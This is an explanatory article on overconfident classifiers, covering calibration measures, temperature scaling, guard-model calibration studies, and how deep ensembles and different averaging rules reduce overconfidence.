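# Ensembles of classifiers as a remedy for overconfident predictions: averaging methods and their limits

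## What is an overconfident classifier, and how is overconfidence measured?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example photographs by species or messages into harmful and harmless. Classifiers built on neural networks usually assign a probability to every class, and their confidence is the probability they assign to the class they predict. A classifier is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy, for example when it makes 1,000 predictions with 95% confidence in each and only 800 are correct. One remedy is to train several classifiers, together called an ensemble, and average their predictions.

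Overconfidence does damage when people act on the predicted probabilities. For example, a platform may block messages whose predicted probability of harm reaches a threshold, allow those with a low probability, and send the uncertain ones to a human reviewer. If an overconfident classifier gives a harmful message a 1% probability, the platform allows it without review.

### From scores to probabilities

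The last layer of a neural classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. Logits can take any value, so a further function has to turn them into probabilities. With several classes this is the softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts it to a probability. This logit is the logarithm of the odds. A logit of 0 gives 50%, a logit of 2 gives 88%, and a logit of 4 gives 98%.

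Guard models are language models trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. They generate their verdict as a word, so computing their confidence takes one extra step. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies the softmax to only the logits of the two candidate words, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

Training adjusts the network to lower its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true class, averaged over the training examples. The loss on an example is 0.01 if the true class gets 99%, 0.11 if it gets 90%, and 4.6 if it gets 1%. With unlimited data, minimizing this loss would not cause overconfidence, since the expected log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. But real training sets are finite, and Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in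 *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence. Doubling the logit in a two-class problem, for instance, moves a prediction from 88% to 98% without changing the predicted class. On new data, some of the predictions are wrong, and the network's confidence in those is inflated too.

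Guo and colleagues tracked this process in a 110-layer image network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. When they lowered the learning rate at epoch 250, test error and test log loss both dropped. Log loss then began to rise while the error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%, so the network's probabilities were overfitting even as its classifications improved. Miscalibration also grew with the depth and width of the network and with weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights), although they did not claim to have proved causation.

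### Calibration and its measures

A classifier is calibrated when confidence and accuracy agree at every level, so that about 80% of its predictions at 80% are right. If $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Researchers can't measure calibration exactly on a finite sample because few predictions have exactly the same confidence. They therefore group predictions with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points lie along the diagonal for a calibrated classifier and below it for an overconfident one.

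The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighting each group m by its share of the n predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, which fall into three groups:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
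|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 14 | 70% | 10 points |
| 30 | 80% | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 50 | 95% | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 12.5 percentage points. Average confidence over all 100 predictions is 83.5% and accuracy is 75%, a difference of 8.5 points. The ECE is larger because it uses the absolute value of each gap, so the underconfidence in the first group does not cancel part of the overconfidence in the other two. An ECE alone therefore does not show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident.

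ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins, and Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, warn that estimates of it can be strongly biased. A classifier can also have a low ECE without being useful. For example, if a set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, a classifier that gives every item a 50% probability of being harmful has an ECE of zero.

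Two other measures, the log loss (now computed on test data) and the Brier score, avoid bins by scoring each prediction separately. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability of harm and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), averaged over all items. The two differ mainly in how they penalize confident errors. If a harmful item is given a 1% probability of harm, its Brier penalty is 0.98 and its log loss is 4.6. At 0.01%, the Brier penalty rises only slightly, since it cannot exceed 1, while the log loss doubles to 9.2. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that the expected score is best when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Both also improve when a classifier separates the classes better, so a lower value does not by itself establish better calibration.

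AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration. For example, halving every logit in a two-class problem changes all the probabilities except those at 50% but does not change the AUROC.

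### Temperature scaling, and what became of the 2017 finding

The standard correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. The engineer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. At T = 2, for example, a two-class prediction of 98% becomes 88%. The largest logit remains the largest, so the predicted class stays the same. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. Guo and colleagues found that it beat more flexible corrections on most of their image tests, and fitting T took a fraction of a second.

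Their larger claim was that networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated over time. LeNet, a small network design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.85% on CIFAR-100, less than a third of the newer network's. Across most of their image and text datasets, the ECE was between 4% and 10%.

Later image classifiers did not continue the trend. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families and found that several of the newest, including the Vision Transformer, were highly accurate and well calibrated. Larger models within a family tended to be slightly worse calibrated on familiar images, but calibration varied more between families than with size. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three still newer designs were underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, classified 86.2% of its test images correctly but had an ECE of 9.4% because it was underconfident.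 Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 1.6%.

Hekler and colleagues also found the main limit of temperature scaling, which is that a fitted temperature is reliable only while new inputs resemble the data used to fit it. On artificially corrupted images, accuracy drops faster than confidence, which pushes any model towards overconfidence. This at first improved the calibration of the underconfident models, because it offset their underconfidence. Fitting a temperature on clean images had already removed that underconfidence, so corruption made the scaled models overconfident. For EVA, another of the three designs, temperature scaling left the ECE 1.8 points higher than no correction at the second-worst level of corruption and 3.4 points higher at the worst.

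For language models, the evidence still points mostly to overconfidence. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites findings that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training step that fits a model's answers to people's preferences, may harm the calibration of its output probabilities. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models on judging whether content should be flagged, and all six were overconfident. The temperatures that best calibrated them ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. These were open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

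### Two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier can be right to assign a probability well below 100% for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. If half of all raters find a joke abusive, more examples will not settle its label. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, as when a message uses slang absent from the training data, and more examples would reduce it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that this division is a modelling convention. For example, a remark that is ambiguous alone may become clear once the classifier receives the surrounding conversation.

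Missing knowledge matters most for out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source or are of a different kind than the training data. A classifier that is well calibrated on inputs resembling its training data may be poorly calibrated on these. Such inputs are hard to avoid in harm detection, because people who want to get past a filter look for inputs unlike those it was trained on.

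### Guard models

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets, some of users' prompts and others of chatbots' responses. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. On the prompt set that Liu and colleagues examined in detail, several models, including WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. Calibration also varied with the chatbot that wrote the response. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on one chatbot's responses and 37.3% on another's.

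One experiment suggests that some of the false certainty comes from the classifier's sensitivity to single suggestive words. The first Llama Guard assigned "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the prompt was blank, but only 18.2% when the prompt was just the word "unsafe".

On jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% with an ECE of 34.9%. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are truly harmful with the share of harmful items flagged. By that measure the model looks excellent, but the high ECE shows that its probabilities were unreliable on these prompts. Overconfidence alone cannot explain that ECE. If both figures follow the usual definitions, an F1 of 92.8% allows errors on at most about 13% of the items, and overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the share of errors. At least 21 points must then come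 from predictions that were right more often than their confidence implied. Lowering confidence across all predictions would therefore have been the wrong correction for most of the gap.

All nine models date from 2024 or earlier. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, provide a newer comparison of 13 guard models, averaged over seven test sets. Five of them are:

| Guard model | Released | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
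|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 2024 | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 2024 | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 2025 | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 2025 | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard (8B) | 2026 | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |

The two models from 2025 are worse calibrated than the two from 2024. Llama Guard 4 has an unusually high log loss of 1.69. A classifier that always answered 50% would score 0.69, so some of Llama Guard 4's errors must be extremely confident, although they barely affect its ECE. Lek and colleagues also measured this kind of failure directly with the overconfident error rate, which is the share of all items that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard, the best in the table, is their own model, and nobody else has yet confirmed its lead. It compares how probable the text would be under the labels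 "unsafe" and "safe", instead of predicting the label from the text. *ProbGuard* (2026) describes another guard explicitly designed to be well calibrated, which estimates the risk of a response from its opening tokens.

Papers can report very different expected calibration errors (ECE) for the same classifier on the same dataset. For WildGuard on the OpenAI Moderation dataset, Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 33.8%, while Lek and colleagues report 20.6%. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, the figures are 19.8% and 8.0%. Rankings within one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons across studies.

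Temperature scaling gave mixed results on guard models. Liu and colleagues had no held-out data for many of their datasets, so they fitted each temperature on a single small one, XSTest, and applied it to the rest. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts barely changed, from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Hu's six general-purpose models improved much more, with ECE falling by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu fitted the temperature on one half of a pooled set of items and tested it on the other half, so the fitting and test data matched. A moderation service facing new kinds of attack is closer to the situation of Liu and colleagues.

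Hu's results also show that we can learn little about a moderator from a single calibration figure. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless items. Its ECE was 36.8% overall, but 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models Hu ranked, 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful content.

Hu then simulated human review by setting aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident. The error rate on the remaining half was 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 17.3% on all items. For OLMo-2-7B it was still 24.7%, compared with 32.2%, because many of its errors were among its most confident answers. Temperature scaling cannot get those errors reviewed, because it doesn't change the order of the items by confidence.

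## Why does averaging several classifiers lower their confidence?

Unlike temperature scaling, averaging several classifiers lowers confidence mainly on the items where the classifiers disagree. If three classifiers each give "harmless" a probability of 98%, their average is also 98%. If the third instead gives 98% to "harmful", the average for "harmless" drops to 66%. A moderation service that sends uncertain items to a human reviewer would then send this one.

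### From bagging to deep ensembles

In 1990, Hansen and Salamon pioneered ensembles of neural networks that start training from different random weights. A few years later, Krogh and Vedelsby showed that when the predictions are numbers and the measure is squared error, the error of the averaged prediction equals the members' average error minus their spread around that prediction. Disagreement among the members therefore lowers the ensemble's error, provided it does not come from making the members worse.

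Leo Breiman made ensemble members differ by changing their training data. In his bagging method (1996), each member trains on its own random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. Breiman mostly had decision trees in mind, which change a great deal when their data change. His random forests (2001) also restrict each tree to random subsets of the input features. This restriction makes each tree a worse classifier, but Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, note that random forests generally outperform bagged trees, which outperform single trees.

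Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, adapted the idea to large neural networks and to the problem of overconfidence. Their recipe is short:

1. Take a network that outputs class probabilities, and train it with a proper scoring rule such as the log loss.
2. Make M copies and give each its own random starting weights. The recommended number is five.
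3. Train each copy on the whole training set, separately from the others and with the items in a different random order.
4. Optionally, add adversarial training. For each training input, find the small change that raises the loss fastest, shift the input by 1% of its range in that direction, and train on the shifted input too, with the original label.
5. To classify a new input x, run all M networks and average the probabilities they give to each class k:

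$$\bar p(k \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(k \mid x)$$

The recipe leaves out bagging because it made the results worse. The probability that a given item appears at least once in N random draws with replacement from N items is $1-(1-1/N)^N$, or about 63% when N is large, so a bagged network misses more than a third of the training set. Methods that always reach the same solution from the same data need this resampling to produce different members, but neural networks don't, because they can reach many different solutions from the same data. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) also warns that resampling often harms deep networks because each member has less data to learn from.

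Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles of one to ten networks on ImageNet, a collection of roughly a million photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Members | Error rate | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Adding the second member reduced the log loss by 0.092, while adding members six to ten reduced it by only 0.020 in total. Ten years later, Gillis and Trappenberg still rate deep ensembles as the gold standard among the methods in their survey, but also among the most computationally demanding, since an ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation to train and use as a single network.

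### The confidence of the average

The average can never be more confident than its members are on average. The proof takes two lines. No member gives any class k a higher probability than it gives to the class it predicts:

$$p_m(k) \le \max_j p_m(j)$$

Averaging both sides over the members gives

$$\bar p(k) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_j p_m(j)$$

The right-hand side is the members' average confidence. The inequality holds for every class, including the class $k^*$ that the ensemble predicts, so the ensemble's confidence $\bar p(k^*)$ is at most this average. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) proves the same result for groups of inputs on which the ensemble has similar confidence.

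Subtracting one side from the other shows where the drop comes from:

$$\text{average confidence of members} - \text{confidence of ensemble} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[\max_j p_m(j) - p_m(k^*)\right]$$

The term in brackets is zero for every member that predicts the same class as the ensemble, so only members that predict a different class lower the confidence. They lower it more when they assign that class a higher probability.

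Suppose three members of an ensemble assign probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.10 to the true class of a two-class item. Their confidences are 99%, 95% and 90%, because the third gives the wrong class a probability of 0.90. These confidences average 94.7%, but the ensemble's confidence is (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.10)/3 = 68%. The whole drop of 26.7 points comes from the third member's disagreement, since the ensemble's confidence would have been 94.7% if that member had given the true class 0.90 instead of 0.10.

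This helps correct overconfidence because when two members predict different classes, at least one must be wrong. Averaging therefore lowers confidence only on items that at least one member has misclassified. It usually raises accuracy too, as it did on ImageNet, which further narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Together, these effects can overcorrect, and Wu and Gales found that averaging already calibrated members produces an underconfident ensemble.

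### The log loss of the average

Averaging also limits the damage from confident errors, which the log loss measures. The negative logarithm is a convex function, meaning that a straight line between two points on its curve lies above the curve. For convex functions, Jensen's inequality states that the function of an average is at most the average of the function. If y is the true class, then

$$-\log \bar p(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p_m(y)$$

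In the example, the three members have log losses of 0.010, 0.051 and 2.303, which average 0.788. The averaged prediction has a log loss of −log 0.68 = 0.386. Abe and colleagues call the difference, here 0.402, the Jensen gap and use it to measure disagreement among the members. The gap is zero only when all members give the true class the same probability.

Averaging reduces log loss most when one member is confidently wrong. A single network that gives the true class a probability near zero can have a very large log loss. In an ensemble of five, if one member gives the true class 99%, the average is at least 0.99/5 = 19.8%, so the log loss cannot exceed 1.62 however wrong the other four are.

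Both inequalities compare the ensemble with its average member, so the ensemble can still do worse than its best member. In the example, the first member had a log loss of 0.010, far below the ensemble's 0.386, and the first two without the third would have scored 0.030. This matters little to an engineer who trains five networks in the same way, because none of them is reliably the best and nobody knows in advance which will fail on a given item. It matters more when the members vary in quality. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 language models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Voting differs from averaging probabilities, but averaging doesn't rule out this outcome either.

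The inequalities also do not guarantee better accuracy. In *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, Mattei and Garreau (2023) proved that when all members can be expected to perform equally well, adding one never raises the ensemble's expected loss if the loss is convex. They also proved that this guarantee fails for nonconvex losses. The log loss and the Brier score are convex, but the error rate is not, because it counts a prediction as fully right or fully wrong depending on which side of a boundary it falls.

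Adding members eventually lowers the error rate on items that a very large ensemble would classify correctly and raises it on items that it would get wrong. Suppose each member has an independent 40% chance of classifying a certain two-class item correctly and is almost certain of its answer either way. An ensemble of three is then right about 35% of the time, and an ensemble of five about 32%. Mattei and Garreau demonstrated both effects with a network that distinguishes melanomas from benign skin lesions. They created the members with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each run. Overall accuracy showed no clear trend as the ensemble grew, because gains on one group of images offset losses on the other. The log loss fell in both groups, so an ensemble can become less overconfident about a mistake even while it keeps making it.

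### Errors that the members share

Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between members. Let each member's error on an item be the difference between its output and the ideal one. Suppose that these errors have variance s² and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of M errors is made up of M variances of size s² and M(M − 1) covariances of size ρs². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average error:

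$$\text{variance} = \rho s^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,s^2}{M}$$

The second term shrinks as members are added, but the first does not depend on M. The percentages below show how much of a single member's error variance remains:

| Correlation of errors | 1 member | 5 members | 10 members | No limit on members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 84% | 82% | 80% |

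If the correlation between members is 0.5, averaging five of them leaves 60% of a single member's variance, and adding more can't reduce it below 50%. At any correlation below 1, five members achieve four fifths of the possible reduction, which helps explain why small ensembles are common.

The ImageNet results follow the same pattern, a constant plus a term proportional to 1/M. Fitting a curve of that form to the log losses for one and ten members gives 0.808 for five members, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured 0.809. As the number of members grows, the curve levels off at about 0.77. That figure is an extrapolation, but it suggests that most of the single network's log loss of 0.959 would remain however many networks were averaged. Part of the remaining loss comes from ambiguous photographs, and part from mistakes that every network of this design makes.

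Language models share a large part of their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines Fermi estimation, the rough guessing of quantities that are hard to look up. The errors of two different models on the same question had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme questions. If the errors had been independent, combining 15 models would have reduced the error by a factor of 3.87, the square root of 15. On one set of questions the actual factor was 1.00, meaning no reduction. When the same model answered a question repeatedly, the random deviations from its own average were practically uncorrelated, so combining many answers from one model removes this randomness but not the error those answers share. Mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared errors, but they explained little, since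 removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers hardly changed the models' average error.

These were numerical estimates rather than classifications, but the Colombian law questions show similar behaviour in a task with fixed options. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was often wrong.

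A better combining rule may not solve the problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, in a simplified case where every pair of models has the same positive correlation, the probability of error approaches a minimum above zero as the number of models grows, even with the best possible combining rule. Lowering that minimum requires models that make fewer errors or whose errors are less correlated.

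### Where the differences come from

Members of a deep ensemble share the same design and training data, and differ only in their starting weights and the order of the training items. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, investigated why so little variation is enough. They trained networks of three sizes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then compared the networks by the angle between their weights, treated as vectors, and by the share of test images on which two networks predicted different classes.

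Networks trained from different starting points reached similar accuracy, but their weights were essentially unrelated and they disagreed on many images. Snapshots from a single training run mostly agreed. Fort and colleagues also varied the weights of trained networks in several ways, such as applying dropout or adding random noise. The altered networks made nearly the same predictions as the originals, even when their weights were very different. At a given level of accuracy, separately trained networks disagreed more than any of these variants, and the gap grew with harder datasets and stronger networks.

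Averaging networks that make the same predictions does not change their confidence. Fort and colleagues measured how much the predicted probabilities of networks trained on CIFAR-10 differed on SVHN, a set of digit images that was not in their training data. On their scale, where zero means identical predictions, separately trained networks scored 0.384, snapshots from one training run 0.153, and one of the noise methods only 0.034.

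A further experiment varied the starting weights and the data order separately. Both made the networks differ, but the starting weights mattered more. The effect of the data order was larger at high learning rates, where each batch of examples moves the weights further. With both held fixed, networks trained on Google's TPU chips made exactly the same predictions, but networks trained on graphics processors did not.

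More recent work supports training members separately. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tests a method that needs fewer computing resources, in which the members share most of their weights and differ only in how they scale each layer's inputs and outputs. In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, the four members had almost identical weights and behaved much like a single model, whereas four separately trained networks differed in both weights and predictions.

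### Members fine-tuned from one pretrained model

The networks in those experiments started from random weights, but developers usually build a guard model from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. They then fine-tune it, or train it further, on labelled examples of safe and unsafe content. If every member of the ensemble starts from the same pretrained model, the main source of difference that Fort and colleagues identified nearly disappears.

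*Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) lists what still makes ensemble members differ when they all start from the same pretrained BERT, an early language model that developers often fine-tuned as a classifier. The small output layer added for the new task starts with random weights, the order of the data varies, and dropout adds some noise during training. But fine-tuning tends to leave the weights close to where they started, and ensembles of such models improve only slightly on a single model. Adding a lot of noise to the weights makes the members differ more but also makes them less accurate.

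In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) describe the problem in terms of the loss landscape, the training loss at every possible setting of the weights. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained model end up in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. Sadrtdinov and colleagues improved their ensembles by exploring more of that basin, but members that left it lost the benefit of pretraining and made the ensemble worse.

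*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method, which gives each member slightly different values for a small set of numbers that summarize the pretrained weights. Small differences improved accuracy and calibration, while larger ones increased disagreement but worsened both. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, ensembles built from the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2 kept improving up to 16 members, while four were enough on an easier image task. Such members cannot acquire different basic features. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) states that, in pretrained image networks, members can only reweight what the inherited representation already encodes.

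Using several pretrained models avoids this limit. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) found that when the new task has few examples, ensembles are better if their members come from different pretraining runs. Few organizations can afford to pretrain a large language model five times, but they can fine-tune existing models from different developers. The benefit may be limited, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong give the same wrong answer. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or base architecture, but also when they were individually more accurate, whoever had built them. The Fermi estimation study found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. Mixing developers is therefore a sensible precaution, but the most accurate models may also have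 the most errors in common.

### Cross-validation models are not a deep ensemble

Many teams already have several trained models because they used cross-validation to estimate accuracy. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the data into five parts and trains five models, each on four parts, then tests each model on the remaining one. Averaging the five models requires no extra training. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek et al., 2026) examined 14 papers on medical image segmentation, the task of assigning each point of a scan to an organ or other structure. Ten claimed to use deep ensembles, but seven of those ten had used cross-validation models.

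Members of a deep ensemble all train on the same examples, so they disagree where those examples leave room for different solutions. Models from five-fold cross-validation also disagree because each is trained without a different fifth of the data. If the training set has only a few examples of a rare disease and most of them fall into one fifth, the model trained without that fifth may fail on new cases because it has seen too few examples of the disease.

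To measure the effect, Kirscher and colleagues trained both kinds of ensemble, with five members each and the same settings, on three datasets. These contained 19 magnetic resonance scans, 89 CT scans and 749 photographs of the retina, and several experts had marked every image. Accuracy was practically the same. On the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and the true outline, the two ensembles differed by at most 0.6 points out of 100. The deep ensembles were better calibrated on all three datasets:

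| Dataset | Calibration error, cross-validation models | Calibration error, deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Pelvic MRI | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Abdominal CT | 19.6% | 18.3% |
| Retinal photographs | 19.9% | 17.9% |

The deep ensembles were also slightly better at identifying the scans on which they performed badly, but the differences were not statistically significant. The cross-validation models had one advantage on the CT scans and retinal photographs, where their uncertainty more closely matched the places where the experts disagreed, by about one point on a correlation scale of 100. On images from other hospitals or with unusual anatomy, the two kinds of ensemble performed about equally well.

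The comparison does not isolate the effect of using different data. Each member of the deep ensemble was trained on all the cases, while each cross-validation model was trained on only 80% of them, so some of the improvement in calibration may come from having more data. Training the deep ensemble on one fixed 80% of the cases would have separated the effect of different data from the effect of more data. The practical choice for a developer is the same either way, because the cross-validation models already exist and a deep ensemble requires training five more.

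### When forced disagreement does harm

If averaging lowers confidence only through disagreement, it seems natural to train the members to disagree more. Abe and colleagues show why this can backfire. Their starting point is the Jensen gap, which splits the ensemble's log loss into two parts:

$$\text{log loss of ensemble} = \text{mean log loss of members} - \text{Jensen gap}$$

More disagreement widens the gap, which lowers the ensemble's loss unless the members' own losses rise by more. The three members in the earlier example disagreed strongly, with a gap of 0.402, and the ensemble's log loss was 0.386. Three members that all gave the true class 90% would have no gap, but their ensemble's log loss would be only 0.105.

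Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles, mostly of four networks, on four sets of photographs. They added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalized disagreement, and tried four versions of it at various strengths. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, in line with the traditional advice. For large networks, it made 61% of 134 ensembles worse and had no statistically significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, accuracy was 71.5% with ordinary training, 71.1% with a moderate reward for disagreement and 70.2% with a strong one. The same contrast between small and large networks appeared in log loss, Brier score and ECE, so rewarding disagreement did not improve calibration for large networks either.

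With three classes, every possible prediction is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent 100% for one class. With more classes, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape called a simplex. Large networks classify most items correctly and with high confidence, so their predictions cluster near the correct corner and can only move apart by moving away from it, towards the wrong classes. Suppose two members of an ensemble both give the true class a probability of 99%. If training pushes one down to 90%, the other would have to rise to 108% to keep the average at 99%, which is impossible. The average therefore falls, and the ensemble becomes less confident in a correct answer.

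Numerical predictions are not capped at 100% as class probabilities are, so if one member guesses too high and another too low, their errors can cancel. Abe and colleagues confirmed that ensembles of large networks can benefit from forced disagreement when they predict numbers. Forced disagreement also did less harm to networks trained with label smoothing, which replaces the target of 100% for the true class with a somewhat lower one. Small networks make more errors and less confident predictions, which leaves more room for disagreement to help.

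Training could avoid this harm if it increased disagreement only on items that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong. But Abe and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles correctly classified most of the test images on which the modified ensembles disagreed most. A method that raised disagreement only on errors would have to identify them in advance, and it could then correct them directly.

Penalizing disagreement left 74% of 149 large-network ensembles as good as before or better, but harmed 56% of 82 small-network ensembles. Abe and colleagues suggest that the penalty reduces random variation between networks, much as making the networks larger does, but they have not tested this explanation.

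Combining networks of different designs can increase disagreement without making any member worse. Abe and colleagues formed 1,050 mixed ensembles from 31 network designs for CIFAR-10 and 427 from 92 designs for ImageNet, each with four members of similar accuracy. These did slightly better than single-design ensembles whose members were equally good. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, even though those networks made nearly identical predictions. The best random forests, in contrast, had the most disagreement.

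All of these experiments used image classifiers or small networks for tabular data, so applying their results to guard models is an inference. The inference is plausible for a guard model that is correct and highly confident on most of its inputs, because the geometry is the same. If it holds, a developer with a fixed budget would do better to choose the strongest available members and accept however much they disagree than to train them to disagree.

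## Should one average probabilities, logits or votes?

Deep ensembles usually average probabilities, but alternatives include averaging logits, counting votes, taking the highest score or learning a weight for each member. These rules can produce opposite classifications of the same item, even with the same members.

### Five rules and one example

As before, $p_m(k)$ is the probability that member m gives to class k, and M is the number of members. The corresponding logit is $z_m(k)$, and $\bar p(k)$ is the probability mean defined in the previous section.

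The logit mean averages the logits first and applies the softmax afterwards. The result is the geometric mean of the members' probabilities (the M-th root of their product), rescaled so that the classes add up to 1:

$$\tilde p(k) = \frac{\prod_m p_m(k)^{1/M}}{\sum_j \prod_m p_m(j)^{1/M}}$$

A majority vote uses only the class that each member predicts. The share of votes for class k is

$$v(k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathbf{1}\left[\text{member } m \text{ predicts } k\right]$$

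where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise.

The maximum rule scores each class by the highest probability any member gives it, $\max_m p_m(k)$, and predicts the class with the highest score. In effect, the most confident member classifies the item alone, as *CIXL2* (2011), a paper on evolutionary algorithms, notes in its overview of network ensembles.

Stacking trains a further classifier on the members' outputs. With two classes, a common choice is logistic regression on the logits:

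$$z = b + \sum_m w_m z_m$$

The engineer fits b and the weights on labelled items that the members were not trained on. If b is 0 and every weight is 1/M, stacking reduces to the logit mean.

Suppose three members give a message a harm probability of 0.999, 0.1 and 0.1. Their logits are 6.91, −2.20 and −2.20, which average 0.84, and the sigmoid converts this to 70%. The five rules give:

| Rule | Score for "harmful" | Verdict |
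|---|---|---|
| Probability mean | 40% | harmless |
| Logit mean | 70% | harmful |
| Majority vote | 1 vote of 3 | harmless |
| Maximum | 99.9%, against 90% for "harmless" | harmful |
| Stacking with weights 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 | 22% | harmless |

The stacking weights are invented. They would suit a first member that had often been confidently wrong on the labelled items.

### What one extreme member can do

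If two of the three members give a probability of 0.1, the probability mean cannot exceed (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 40%, however high the first member's probability is. In general, one of M members can shift the probability mean by at most 1/M. The logit mean has no such limit. In the example, it corresponds to a probability above 50% once the first member's odds exceed 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. If the first member gave 99.9999%, the logit mean would correspond to 96%.

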